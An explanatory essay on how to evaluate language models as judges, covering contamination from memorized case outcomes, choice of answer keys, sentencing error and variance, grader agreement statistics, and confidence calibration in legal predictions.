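A model may name the winner of an old case only because its training data contained the judgment. This problem, called contamination, includes exposure to a case's outcome and discussion of it as well as its text. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) warns that models may appear to predict outcomes while relying on information that nobody had when a prediction would have been useful. Researchers can remove such information from a court's account of the facts, but they cannot control what a finished model learned in training.

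### How a case reaches a model before the test

Suppose the tenant's dispute over the stained carpet reached a state appeals court in 2021 and she won. In 2026, a researcher removes the result from the opinion, gives the rest to a model and asks who should get the deposit.

The model's developer may have collected the opinion, because courts publish opinions online. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* assumes that models have "almost certainly" seen the federal appeals opinions it uses, because they cannot be copyrighted and are available on several websites. The result also appears elsewhere. A judge who cites the tenant's case in 2023 may add in parentheses that it held a coffee stain to be ordinary wear. A newsletter for landlords may report the ruling, and a local newspaper may interview the tenant. Leaving the opinion out of the training data would not be enough to keep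 the result out.

Famous cases leave more of these traces than obscure ones, so models probably remember them better. In finance, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) similarly found in *The Memorization Problem* that GPT-4o recalled share prices better for prominent companies.

Invented cases can also end up in the training data. The researchers who write a vignette may publish it with the right answer, and a later model may train on their article. A model that can search the web may also find the article during the test.

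### Remembering the words, the result or the law

A model may be able to reproduce parts of the opinion in the tenant's case word for word, or it may have retained only that she won. Retaining the result is enough to raise a score, and it is harder to detect because there is no passage to compare with the original.

Knowing past cases is also part of a judge's job. A judge who hears another tenant's claim in 2026 ought to know that an appeals court has treated a coffee stain as ordinary wear. Knowing that ruling makes a model better qualified to decide the 2026 case, even though it spoils a test of the model on the 2021 case.

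A multiple-choice test called CaseHOLD shows how hard it is to separate memory from reasoning. Each question is a passage from a US opinion in which the judge cites an earlier case and states its holding, the legal point it decided. The test hides that statement, and the model has to pick it out from five options. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) also tested models with only the citation and the options. Without the passage, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash still picked the right holding 74% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Its score on the full test therefore isn't clean evidence that it can work out a holding from the passage.

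Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest a practical test for when memory is a problem, which is to ask whether an analyst's answer would change if they knew what happened later. Later knowledge would not change the answer to "on what date did the tenant move out?", but it might change the answer to "who should win?", even if it doesn't concern the tenant's own case. For example, if the state's highest court redefined "ordinary wear" in 2023, a model that had learned the new definition would be applying law that the judges of 2021 did not have.

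### Testing on new cases

The most reliable check is to use cases that courts decided after the training cutoff. This can make a large difference, as Lopez-Lira and colleagues found when they asked GPT-4o whether US economic growth in a given quarter was above 2.5% and told it to ignore any information from after 2010. It was right 98% of the time for quarters after 2010 that its training data covered, so the instruction evidently did not work. For quarters after its actual training cutoff, it was right 40% of the time.

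New cases are scarce, however. Suppose a model scores 80% on old cases and would score 68% on new ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, a researcher needs about 210 cases from each period, and the US Supreme Court decides only about 60 argued cases a year. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore warn against using a small sample of new cases to validate a study of old ones. Developers also don't always publish training cutoffs, and cases that are new to one model may be in the training data of its successor.

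Comparing scores before and after the cutoff has another weakness, because the cases may also change over time. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) compares nine models' accuracy on 4,908 European court decisions from 2023 or earlier and 1,099 from 2025 onward. All nine did slightly worse on the recent decisions, by 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the newest models, lost 3.0 points, more than the two models with published cutoffs before 2025, which lost 2.4 and 2.1. Those two could not have seen any of the recent decisions, so they should have lost the most if memory were the reason. Ovcharov thinks the decisions themselves probably changed, and says the comparison limits the possible role of memory without excluding it.

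The comparison is also of limited use for judging because most of the tasks had little to do with who won. The models mainly had to identify the type of court, the form of the document or the area of law. The exception was a set of French cases in which they had to name the outcome from the facts. The best model was right 44% of the time, compared with 32% for always giving the most common outcome. A model that remembered many of those outcomes would have done much better.

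Finding no drop after the cutoff is not conclusive either. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight models on mathematics and physics questions from a 26-month period and found no drop. The models may not have memorized the older material, or they may have memorized it but been unable to use it, if the questions differed enough from the text they had seen.

### Hiding or changing the details

Researchers who want to use old cases can try to make them unrecognizable. Arvin (2025), in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, had a model replace the case names and citations in CaseHOLD passages with fictitious ones. GPT-4o's score, which combines two kinds of accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.744 to 0.728, and 88% of its answers stayed the same. Arvin took this as some assurance that GPT-4o was not reciting from memory, but called it inconclusive.

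In his published example, the rewritten passage has new case names but still cites the same section of a federal statute and quotes the original court's words. A model could recognize the passage from either the citation or the quotation.

Demir repeated the test with 406 passages on ten models, nine of them newer than Arvin's. Fictitious names and citations reduced accuracy by 0.5 to 5.7 points, and removing the cited case's citation reduced it by 0.5 to 5.2. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 83.5% without the citation. So the models had learned a lot of case law but could answer most questions without being told which case they were about. Demir acknowledges that the passages might still have been in the training data.

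Even much more thorough masking can fail. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the transcript of a company's call with investors after removing names, numbers, places and dates. From remarks about production delays and a retail network, the model identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018. It also identified Apple, Meta and Microsoft from every one of their masked calls. A court's account of an unusual dispute may be just as distinctive. Removing more detail makes recognition harder, but it may also remove legally relevant facts, so a low score could mean that the researcher removed too much.

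Researchers can also change a fact that decides the case. If the tenant's coffee stain becomes a hole she burned with an iron, the landlord should probably keep the deposit. A model that still rules for the tenant may be repeating the 2021 result, though it may also have misread the facts or taken a generous view of wear. Researchers can no longer check the model's ruling against the court's decision, so a lawyer has to work out the right result for the altered case.

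Demir changed the options instead. In 1,670 questions, he replaced the correct holding with one from another case and added the option "none of these". Gemini 3.8 Flash still picked a wrong holding in 38% of them, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 86%. Memory should have helped, because a model that had memorized the real holding could have detected that it was missing. Evidently, a model can identify a holding when it appears among the options and still fail to detect its absence.

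### Asking the model to continue the opinion

A direct test of verbatim recall is to give a model the start of a passage and see whether it produces the rest. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) measured the probability that a model would follow 50 tokens of a book with exactly the next 50. As a control, the study used four books that came out after all the models and found no high probabilities for text unique to those books. Judicial opinions issued after a model's release could serve as the same kind of control.

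Judges quote statutes and earlier cases so often that a model may correctly continue a paragraph from an opinion it has never seen. The same problem arose in the book study with quotations from the King James Bible and famous speeches. A researcher should therefore test sentences that appear only in the opinion in question.

A test that finds no memorization shows even less, because another prompt might bring out the memorized text. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore treat the memorization they detect as a minimum. The model may also know who won without knowing any of the opinion's text. A researcher can check for this by giving the model only the case name and asking for the result, but must allow for lucky guesses.

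### Leaks through live search

A model that searches the web during a test can find the judgment even if it was never in the training data. Researchers usually tell the search engine to return only pages from before the decision. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) tested this restriction on forecasting questions whose answers emerged after the models' training, so the models could not have remembered them. Even so, 17% to 19% of the reasoning behind their predictions used information from after the permitted date. Search engines often have unreliable publication dates, and a website may update an old page without changing its date.

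The percentage measures how much a prediction was influenced by information that became public after the permitted date. Zhang and colleagues split the model's explanation into separate claims, checked when each first became public, and measured how much each moved the prediction. If three claims account for 50%, 30% and 20% of the total influence and only the last became public after the permitted date, the leakage is 20%.

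They also had Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B predict the results of 100 US Supreme Court cases as of a date between the hearing and the decision. The leakage was 12% when they only told the model to respect that date, and rose to 33% when they added a search with a date filter.

But the predictions hardly improved, with the score rising from 0.815 to 0.835 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that precedent and other legitimate evidence already provided most of what the model needed. But it seems that this fairly small model neither remembered many of the rulings nor predicted them especially well. If 73% of the appealing parties won, as in the term Stiglitz studied, a forecaster who gave every one of them a 73% chance would score 0.80. A model that remembered half the results and used that forecast for the rest would score about 0.90.

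*TEMPO* (2026), which trains models to use only information from before a cutoff date, also found little leakage in legal predictions, between 0.1% and 4.0% for all the methods it compared. The rates are not directly comparable because the studies measured leakage differently. Both measures also rely on the model's written explanation. If a model had memorized a ruling but its explanation contained only plausible legal reasons, neither study would count a leak.

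### Estimating the score on unseen cases

If a researcher knows roughly how many test cases a model remembers, simple arithmetic gives its score on the rest. Let *r* be the share of cases it remembers, *a* its accuracy on those cases and *u* its accuracy on the others. The observed score *s* is the average of the two, weighted by their shares:

*s* = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *u*, so *u* = (*s* − *r* × *a*) / (1 − *r*).

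Suppose a model scores 80% on a set of cases, has memorized 40% of them, and gets 98% of the memorized cases right. Those cases contribute 0.40 × 0.98 = 0.392 to the score. The other 60% contribute the remaining 0.408, so the model gets 0.408 / 0.60 = 68% of those right.

The researcher rarely knows the remembered share precisely. The table shows what the same observed score of 80% would imply for different shares.

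| Share of cases remembered | Score on the other cases |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 20% | 76% |
| 30% | 72% |
| 40% | 68% |
| 50% | 62% |
| 60% | 53% |

If the share of remembered cases could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, accuracy on unseen cases could be anywhere from 76% to 53%. The estimate falls faster as the share grows, so overlooking some remembered cases distorts it more when there are already many. Even if the share is exactly 40%, only 120 of the 200 cases are unseen, which gives the 68% estimate a margin of error of about 8 points either way. If accuracy on remembered cases is 90% instead of 98%, the estimate for unseen cases rises to 73%.

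One way to estimate the share of cases a model remembers is to give it only their names and ask who won. With two equally likely outcomes, it will guess correctly in half the cases it doesn't remember. If it is right 70% of the time, the remembered share is 40%, because 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.70. This estimate will be too high if the names contain clues, since a model might, for example, correctly guess that the government usually wins.

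The formula gives the model's score on the cases it does not remember, which may differ from the score it would get on all the cases if it had no memory. In Demir's results, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 74% from the citation alone, which implies, after allowing for guesses, that it knew about 68% of the holdings. If it got 98% of those right, its overall score of 88.7% implies about 69% on the rest. But it scored 83.5% on the whole set without the citations. It could probably answer many of the questions about familiar cases from the passage alone, and the unfamiliar cases were harder. For court cases, the difference may go the other way, because the cases a model remembers best are likely to be famous, and famous cases are often difficult.

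### Results that memory cannot explain

Contamination does little to weaken evidence that a model performs poorly. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* changed the names of people and companies in its summaries of split appeals but kept those of states and government agencies, so the cases were only partly disguised. But the models agreed with the court only about half the time, so they can't have been remembering many of the results.

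Memory of one result also cannot explain answers that change correctly with the facts. If a model rules for the tenant when the carpet has a coffee stain and for the landlord when it has a burn, it can't just be repeating that the tenant won in 2021. This is an important strength of experiments that vary one detail, because even if the model has seen the original case, the difference between its two answers depends on what the researcher changed.

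This defense fails if the training data contain the answer for every version, as they might if the researcher has published the experiment.

### Vignettes from published experiments

Posner and Saran repeated two published experiments, a war crimes study from 2016 and a car accident study from 2022. GPT-4o's training data run to October 2023, according to Lopez-Lira and colleagues, and GPT-5 is newer. The war crimes vignette also comes from a real case, so the model could have seen the tribunal's opinion. Posner and Saran mention no test for recall in the abstract of *Judge AI*.

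Some kinds of memorization would not produce these results. If GPT-4o had repeated the tribunal's decision, it would have given the same answer in every version, but its decisions followed the precedent. If it had copied the judges in the published study, it would have favored the sympathetic defendant, but it did not.

The model might instead have memorized the purpose of the experiment. The article on the war crimes case explains that the defendant's character has no legal bearing on the appeal. A model that had learned this would ignore the defendant's character and follow the precedent, as GPT-4o did. The accident experiment has the same problem. A model that had memorized only "Kansas law" would be right in four of the eight versions, but one that had learned from the article which state's law is correct under each test could get all eight right.

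This doesn't mean either model did so. Choosing the right law in the accident case takes only ordinary legal knowledge, including that Wyoming uses the accident rule. A capable model could apply that knowledge without having seen the study, so the perfect score is consistent with both explanations.

Researchers sometimes rewrite published vignettes to keep models from recalling them. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) changed names, settings and numbers, then tested five models for biases that psychologists have found in people. One vignette, based on a discrimination suit against Goldman Sachs, varied only the prestige of the company. The models awarded 1.6 to 3.0 times as much when the company was prestigious, while the human benchmark was 3 times as much. In another vignette, an expert witness came from either Yale or Ohio State, which changed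 the models' ratings of how likely a death sentence was by 0.1 to 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.5 points for people.

The models were evidently not just reproducing the human results. But given the Ethan Allen example, changing the names and numbers is not enough to show that the models failed to recognize the experiments. A model that recognized a well-known test of bias might give the answer the researchers consider unbiased. Contamination would then make the model look fairer than it would be with a real defendant. The same concern applies to the finding that sympathy did not affect GPT-4o's decisions in the war crimes case.

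A better test would use a new dispute whose answer differs from the published one. For example, two colleagues from Ohio could be hurt on a boat in Michigan and treated at a hospital in Indiana. The prompt could include an invented statute that applies the law of the state where the injured person was treated. A model that copied the accident study's answers would choose Michigan or Ohio law, while a model that applied the statute would choose Indiana law. The researcher could then move the hospital to another state and check whether the model's answer changes to that state's law.

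## Measuring quality without an agreed right answer

A model can't recall the result of a new dispute, but the researcher still needs something to score its decision against. If she invented the governing statute, she can write the answer key herself, but few real disputes are that clear-cut. Dworkin thought that hard cases have right answers and Hart disagreed, but their debate doesn't give her an answer key. A prison sentence may have no single correct length.

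### Five kinds of answer key

Researchers have used or proposed five answer keys, and each measures something different.

| Answer key | What a match shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenters' reading of the law | The decision follows the law as they understand it | Other lawyers may read the law differently |
| The original court's decision | The decision agrees with one judge or panel | That court may have been wrong |
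| Reversal or approval on appeal | The decision agrees with a higher court | Most losing parties never appeal |
| The average of several judges | The decision is typical | The judges may share an error |
| Expert grades | Experts approve of the decision or its reasons | Experts disagree, and good writing can sway them |

The same ruling can score well under one answer key and badly under another. Suppose a model awards the tenant her deposit. The ruling is right under the first key, because the researcher thinks a coffee stain is ordinary wear, but wrong under the second, because the real judge sided with the landlord. The third key gives no score because the tenant never appealed. Six of nine judges who read the file side with her, and a law professor finds the result sensible but the opinion badly argued.

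The original court's decision is usually the easiest answer key to obtain. *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* used it to test Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on 150 cases in Israel. The models' recommendations matched the human decisions in 56% to 68% of cases, and the models consistently leaned toward rehabilitation. Scoring the models this way counts every disagreement as the model's mistake. If the original decisions were too strict, some of those disagreements were improvements, but the agreement rate would be the same.

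Reversals on appeal carry a higher court's authority but don't establish how often the lower court is wrong, because the higher court checks only the decisions that are appealed. Suppose a court issues 1,000 rulings, the losing parties appeal 100 and the higher court reverses 11. The error rate is about 1% if all the other rulings were correct, but 11% if the unappealed rulings were wrong as often as the appealed ones. Appeals courts also often defer to the trial judge on which witness to believe, so a ruling can survive even if the higher court would have decided the case differently.

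### Closer to the average judge

In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, Perry, Elyoseph and Solomon (2026) used the average sentence given by 123 retired judges as the benchmark for sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. Some prompts contained only the task, some added worked examples, and some asked the model to reason step by step. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'.

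Perry and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence, so they used the judges' average as a "conservative benchmark". Every model deviated less from that average than the judges did. They argue that models that do better even by this minimal standard are "closer to any plausible ground truth", and that well-prompted models can therefore sentence more accurately than judges.

A standard formula makes it possible to check that argument. Take the gap between each sentence and the right one, square it, and average the results. This expected squared error has two parts:

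expected squared error = (average sentence − right sentence)² + variance.

The first part measures how far the decision-makers are off as a group. The second part, the square of the standard deviation, measures how much they differ from one another. When everyone has decided the same case, the second part is noise.

Suppose the judges' sentences follow a bell curve with an average of 8 years and a standard deviation of 3, and a model always gives 10. The model is 2 years from the judges' average, closer than a typical judge, who is about 2.4 years from it. But if the right sentence is 5 years, the model is less accurate than the judges. Their mean squared error is (8 − 5)² + 3² = 18, and the model's is (10 − 5)² = 25. The model also does worse when error is measured in plain years, because it is off by 5 and the judges are off by about 3.5 on average.

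The comparison changes with the right sentence.

| Right sentence | Judges' expected squared error | Model's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 18 | 25 |
| 6 years | 13 | 16 |
| 7 years | 10 | 9 |
| 8 years | 9 | 4 |
| 10 years | 13 | 0 |

The model does better whenever the right sentence is above 6.75 years. More generally, let *d* be the distance between the model's sentence and the judges' average, *b* the distance between that average and the right sentence, and *σ* the judges' standard deviation. Assume that *d* is smaller than *σ*, which is what it means here for the model to be closer to the average than the judges are. The inference then holds in three situations:

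- The model's sentence equals the judges' average.
- The judges' average is right, or it is wrong and the model departs from it in the direction of the right sentence.
- The model departs in the wrong direction, but *b* is less than (*σ*² − *d*²) / 2*d*. In the example this is (9 − 4) / 4, or 1.25 years.

So the claim about "any plausible ground truth" is too strong, unless the model's sentence exactly equals the judges' average or the right sentence cannot plausibly lie far on the other side of that average. A weaker version is reasonable. Someone who thinks the judges are equally likely to be too harsh or too lenient, by similar amounts, should expect a smaller error from the model. The disagreement is then about whether judges as a group are too harsh or too lenient, and sentencing data cannot settle that without a view of what punishment is for. Someone who thinks prison should mainly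 rehabilitate may regard 8 years as far too long, while someone who wants punishment to match the harm may think it too short.

*Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, a book chapter, makes the same point against the legal scholar Vincent Chiao. Chiao thinks we should compare computers with existing sentencing practice rather than with an ideal no court has achieved. The chapter accepts that a small improvement is worth having, but argues that we cannot recognize an improvement until we know which ideal it should bring us closer to.

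A model can also come close to the judges' average without weighing the facts. A program that printed "8 years" without reading the case would be closer to the average than any judge who chose another number. With two cases, it would need to store only two numbers. A better test would use many cases of different severity, so that researchers could check whether the model's sentences rise and fall with the judges'. *Comparing AI and Human judges*, a pilot study that used real criminal cases, found a strong correlation between the models' sentences and the courts'. But correlation ignores the overall level of punishment, so a model that doubled every sentence the courts gave would still correlate perfectly with them.

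The lower variation that Perry and colleagues found is valuable even if the argument about accuracy fails, because a sentence should not depend on which judge hears the case. A court could try to reduce variation without adopting the model's sentences, for example by showing each judge what her colleagues would impose.

### How far experts agree

Expert grading avoids reducing a decision to one number, but the experts have to agree with each other. Raina and colleagues measured agreement among the three law students who rated GPT-5.4's reasoning. When the students rated how comprehensively each step covered the issues compared with the European court's own assessment, their agreement coefficient was 0.09, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Three models that graded by the same criteria reached 0.41.

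The students agreed more than you would expect from a coefficient of 0.09. Their ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time. The coefficient is low partly because they gave almost everything a high mark, so they were likely to agree often by chance. For example, suppose two graders each pass 95 of 100 opinions, and only one opinion fails with both. They agree on 92 opinions, but they would be expected to agree on 90.5 by chance (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905), so a coefficient of this kind is only (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.16.

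Raina and colleagues give this explanation, and all three students ranked the three prompts in the same order. The grades are therefore useful for comparing prompts across many answers, but much less useful for deciding which of two opinions is better, because most small differences in grade may depend on who did the grading.

The models' higher agreement does not make them better graders. Each model's marks correlated only weakly with the students' average, at between 0.16 and 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match. Raina and colleagues conclude that the models were following a pattern they shared instead of human judgment, and warn that "reliability is not validity". The models were also too generous in marking the hardest step, which is weighing a restriction on speech against the reasons for it.

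But the correlation must be weak partly because the students' own marks are unreliable. If 0.09 is roughly the reliability of one student's mark, the average of three students' marks has a reliability of 3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09), or 0.23. Even a grader who knew the true quality of every answer would then correlate at only about 0.48 (the square root of 0.23) with the students' average. Compared with that ceiling, GPT-5.5's 0.33 is respectable and Claude Opus 4.7's 0.16 is still poor. The study gives little reason to replace human graders with models, which matters for the Pakistani field trial, where models graded opinions. But it can't show that the students were better graders than the models.

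### What law professors preferred

Experts may find it easier to choose between two answers than to grade each one. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 professors who taught contract law from the same textbook. The professors wrote questions of the kind students ask in office hours, and the researchers selected 40. Each professor answered some of them, as did Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and its NotebookLM, which could consult the textbook. The professors then made 2,918 pairwise comparisons of the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

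The professors preferred the model's answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time, and each professor chose the models' answers in at least 56% of comparisons. They flagged 3.5% of the models' answers as likely to mislead students or hinder their learning, compared with 12% of their colleagues' answers. The latter rate ranged from 1% to 40% for individual professors.

Style does not seem to explain the whole result. Longer answers won more often, but the models' answers did better than their length, structure and other measurable features of the writing predicted. The models' lead was also almost as large for hypothetical cases, where the professor has to apply the law to new facts, as for questions about what a case or statute says.

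Even so, Salinas and colleagues asked the professors which answer they would rather give a student, and say that the professors were not grading correctness. A student who asks whether a promise is binding may learn most from an answer that sets out both sides and leaves the result open, but a judge has to decide whether the tenant gets her deposit back. Salinas and colleagues also point out that two opposing answers can both be of high quality, whereas a court ruling on the deposit can adopt only one of them.

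The comparison is also relative, so an answer can beat a colleague's and still be wrong if the colleague's is worse or harder to follow. The harm flags come closer to counting errors, but a legally correct answer may be flagged because it could confuse a beginner, and a subtle error may go unnoticed. The answers were short, and writing them didn't require weighing evidence or satisfying opposing lawyers.

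Salinas and colleagues argue that the professors applied a shared professional standard, because they agreed more than private taste would explain. The evidence for this is weakest on hypothetical cases, which matter most for judging. Two professors who saw the same pair of answers to these questions agreed about 65% of the time. If each had independently picked Gemini's answer 74% of the time, its success rate on those questions, they would have agreed about 62% of the time (0.74² + 0.26²). Agreement was higher on policy questions, at about 77%. The sample may also be unusual, because only 16 of the 60 eligible professors took part and professors from the highest-ranked schools were overrepresented.

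A model was a better substitute for human graders here than in the European study. Llama-4 Maverick, a model from Meta, predicted the professors' majority choice about as well as the professor who agreed most with the others. Perhaps this is because it only had to pick the better of two answers, and one was often clearly better. A court that wants to use a model to grade opinions would need to check it against human graders on the same kind of opinion and the same grading task.

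### Measures that need no answer key

Researchers can learn something about a decision-maker without knowing the right answer to any case. They can check whether it decides the same case the same way each time, responds to changes that should matter, and ignores changes that shouldn't. Experts can also review its reasons without knowing who wrote them.

Measuring **consistency** gives a minimum for the error. If 80 of 100 judges rule for the tenant and 20 for the landlord, at least 20 are wrong, assuming the case has one right answer. If the prison sentences that judges give in the same case have a standard deviation of 3 years, their mean squared error is at least the variance, 9, whatever the right sentence is. The same reasoning applies to a model whose answer changes between runs.

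But a consistent decision-maker can give the same wrong answer every time. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, by Sun, Zappala and colleagues, repeated a mock jury experiment with GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, varying details including the defendant's race and social status and the number of allegations. According to NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, the models' verdicts varied less than people's and the models had a higher threshold for finding someone guilty, but they showed the same psychological biases as people.

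Agreement between different models doesn't show that they are right either. *Comparing AI and Human judges* found that its models agreed closely with one another, but models trained on much of the same text may have learned the same mistakes.

**Response to relevant changes** can be measured without an agreed right answer because lawyers can often agree on which way a change in the case should move the outcome, even when they disagree about the amount. There may be no agreed value for a broken arm, but making the injury permanent should not reduce the award. A researcher can make the injury worse and see whether the damages rise. A test of this kind measured GPT-4o's response to precedent in the war crimes appeal.

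It is much harder to say how large the response should be, especially when the precedent is weak, as it was in that appeal. The same problem affects tests of how models respond to lawyers. The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) reports a finding that AI "judges" can be "very persuadable". But a researcher cannot call a model too persuadable without an answer key that shows which arguments deserved to succeed.

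The usual test for bias is whether a judgment stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* varied the defendant's sexual orientation and collected 3,236 sentencing recommendations from six models. On average, the models recommended longer sentences for heterosexual defendants than for LGBTQ defendants. If that detail alone changes the sentence, something is wrong, even if no one knows what the right sentence is. But the test doesn't show whether the models were too harsh on one group or too lenient on the other.

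People may also disagree about whether a detail is irrelevant. The differences in that study were concentrated in scenarios where sexual orientation was significant. Suppose a gay man hits someone who has been shouting homophobic abuse at him. A judge may properly treat the abuse as provocation, and the man's orientation helps explain its effect. The researcher has to decide in advance whether orientation should matter in that scenario, and so has to decide part of the right answer.

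A decision-maker can pass all three tests and still be badly wrong. A program that calculated the right prison sentence and then doubled it would be perfectly consistent, punish serious crimes more than minor ones, and ignore race and sexual orientation. The tests compare a decision-maker's decisions with each other, so they cannot detect an error that affects every decision in the same way.

**Blind review of reasons** might catch such a program if the program had to explain why a shoplifter should serve four years. Reviewers can also spot contradictions without knowing the right result. In the case about printouts sent to a prisoner, GPT-5.4 suggested that the authorities had lacked a legal basis, which would have been enough to find a violation. But it moved on to the next step without drawing a firm conclusion.

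Reviewers can assess only the reasons they see. GPT-5.4 generated an average of roughly 1,700 to 3,600 tokens of hidden reasoning per case, depending on the prompt, but the students graded only the final text. The same limit applies to any review of written opinions, because judges' private deliberations are hidden too. Blinding is also difficult, because an experienced reader may recognize a model's style.

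A larger problem is that reviewers may reward good writing instead of a sound decision. A researcher could test this by having the same model write two opinions on the tenant's case, one in her favor and one in the landlord's, and giving each to different reviewers. If both opinions got equally high marks, either the case was evenly balanced or the reviewers were grading the writing. Repeating the test on a case where the law clearly favors the tenant would help separate these explanations, because reviewers who were grading the decision should give the opinion favoring the landlord a lower mark.

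## Average agreement and reliability in a single case

Whichever answer key a researcher chooses, the score is an average over many cases, while each party has only one case. Suppose an appeals court decides 1,000 appeals and reverses the lower court in 200. A model decides the same appeals and also reverses in 200, but the court reversed in only 100 of those.

| | Model reverses | Model affirms | Total |
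|---|---|---|---|
| Court reverses | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Court affirms | 100 | 700 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Suppose a court and a model decide the same 1,000 appeals. Each reverses 20% of the time, and they reach the same result in 800 cases, so the agreement rate is 80%. Yet of the 200 appellants who won in court, 100 would lose before the model. In another 100 cases, the model would reverse a judgment that the court affirmed. The two kinds of error cancel out in the totals, so an administrator who compared only the reversal rates would not notice them.

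A program that affirmed every appeal without reading it would also agree with the court 80% of the time, and all 200 of those appellants would lose. The example treats the court's decisions as correct.

### Kappa and the base rate

Cohen's kappa, like the coefficient for the law students' ratings, corrects for matches due to chance. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, use it to compare models with people in grading chatbot answers. The formula is

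κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement one would expect by chance. Two decision-makers who each reversed 20% of appeals at random would both reverse in 4% of cases (0.2 × 0.2) and both affirm in 64% (0.8 × 0.8), so *P*ₑ is 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. Chance alone would produce 68 points of agreement, which leaves 32 to earn, and the model earned 12 of them. For the program that always affirms, *P*ₑ is 0.80 and kappa is zero.

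A widely used scale labels kappa values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", but the label means little without the base rate, here the court's 20% reversal rate. If the court and the model each reversed half of all appeals and still agreed 80% of the time, kappa would be 0.60. Kappa also gives equal weight to wrongly denying an appeal and wrongly granting one, though a legal system may consider one error worse than the other.

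The columns of the table are more useful to a litigant than the overall agreement rate of 80%, because agreement depends on how the model rules. The court agrees with 700 of the model's 800 decisions to affirm, or 87.5%, but with only half of its decisions to reverse.

Two models with the same score can also get different people's cases wrong. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes research on "model multiplicity", the finding that equally accurate models often give conflicting predictions about the same individual. A second model could reverse the 100 appeals that the first one missed, plus 100 others that the court affirmed. It would have the same reversal rate, agreement rate and kappa as the first. But the two models might have no reversals in common, and an appellant's result would then depend on which model the court had bought.

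### What a single ruling would need

Bias is error that leans in one direction on average. The model in the example has no bias in its overall reversal rate, but a court could rely on it for a ruling only if it were also unbiased in similar cases. If most of the appellants who wrongly lost had no lawyer, and most of those who wrongly won had one, the model would be biased against people without lawyers even though the two kinds of error were equally common.

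The model would also need to give largely consistent results when it judges the same file repeatedly. Even then, it could get the same 100 appellants' cases wrong in every run.

The model's confidence should also be calibrated. To check this, researchers group its answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. If a model gives 90% confidence to 100 rulings and 75 of them are correct, the gap for that group is 15 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

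Even perfect calibration may not help with a single case. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence has a calibration error of zero. The model in the example could attach "80% sure" to all 1,000 rulings and be perfectly calibrated, but this would not help a judge find the 200 disagreements. For that, the model's confidence also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

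If a model's confidence reliably indicates how likely it is to be right, a court can use selective decision, in which the model decides only the cases where its confidence passes a threshold and a judge decides the rest. The court would need evidence that the model's error rate is low in the cases it decides, measured separately for each outcome and for different kinds of party.

### How well stated confidence tracks accuracy

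Models usually report very high confidence when they answer legal questions. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave three consumer products 60 scenarios in Indian contract law and asked for a verdict and a confidence score from 1 to 10. Average confidence was between 8.8 and 9.4. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of 9 or more in four scenarios, Perplexity in nine and Meta AI in 19.

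Ten of the scenarios concerned specific performance, a court order to carry out a contract. A 2018 amendment changed this from a discretionary remedy into the normal one. ChatGPT got seven right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. John and colleagues suspect that the many judgments from before the amendment outweighed it in the models' training, but their test could not establish the cause. They also acknowledge that their prompt may have raised the confidence scores, because it told the models to act as a senior jurist and reach a definitive conclusion.

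Demir also measured the models' stated confidence in a small pilot, as part of his test with missing holdings. When models picked a holding even though none of the options was right, their stated confidence averaged 0.91 out of 1.

In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the facts of 200 European Court of Human Rights cases and had them estimate the probability that the court had found a violation. The expected calibration error was 15.8 percentage points for Opus and 20.5 for GPT-5.5. Part of this error may be due to the sample. Half of the 200 cases had no violation, compared with about 10% of the full set, so a model that gave high probabilities because the court usually finds violations would look overconfident.

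The probabilities did help distinguish cases with a violation from cases without one. Given one of each, Opus gave the higher probability to the case with the violation 83% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 85% of the time. But a simple program based on word frequencies was right 84% of the time, so the models' understanding of the text gave them no clear advantage.

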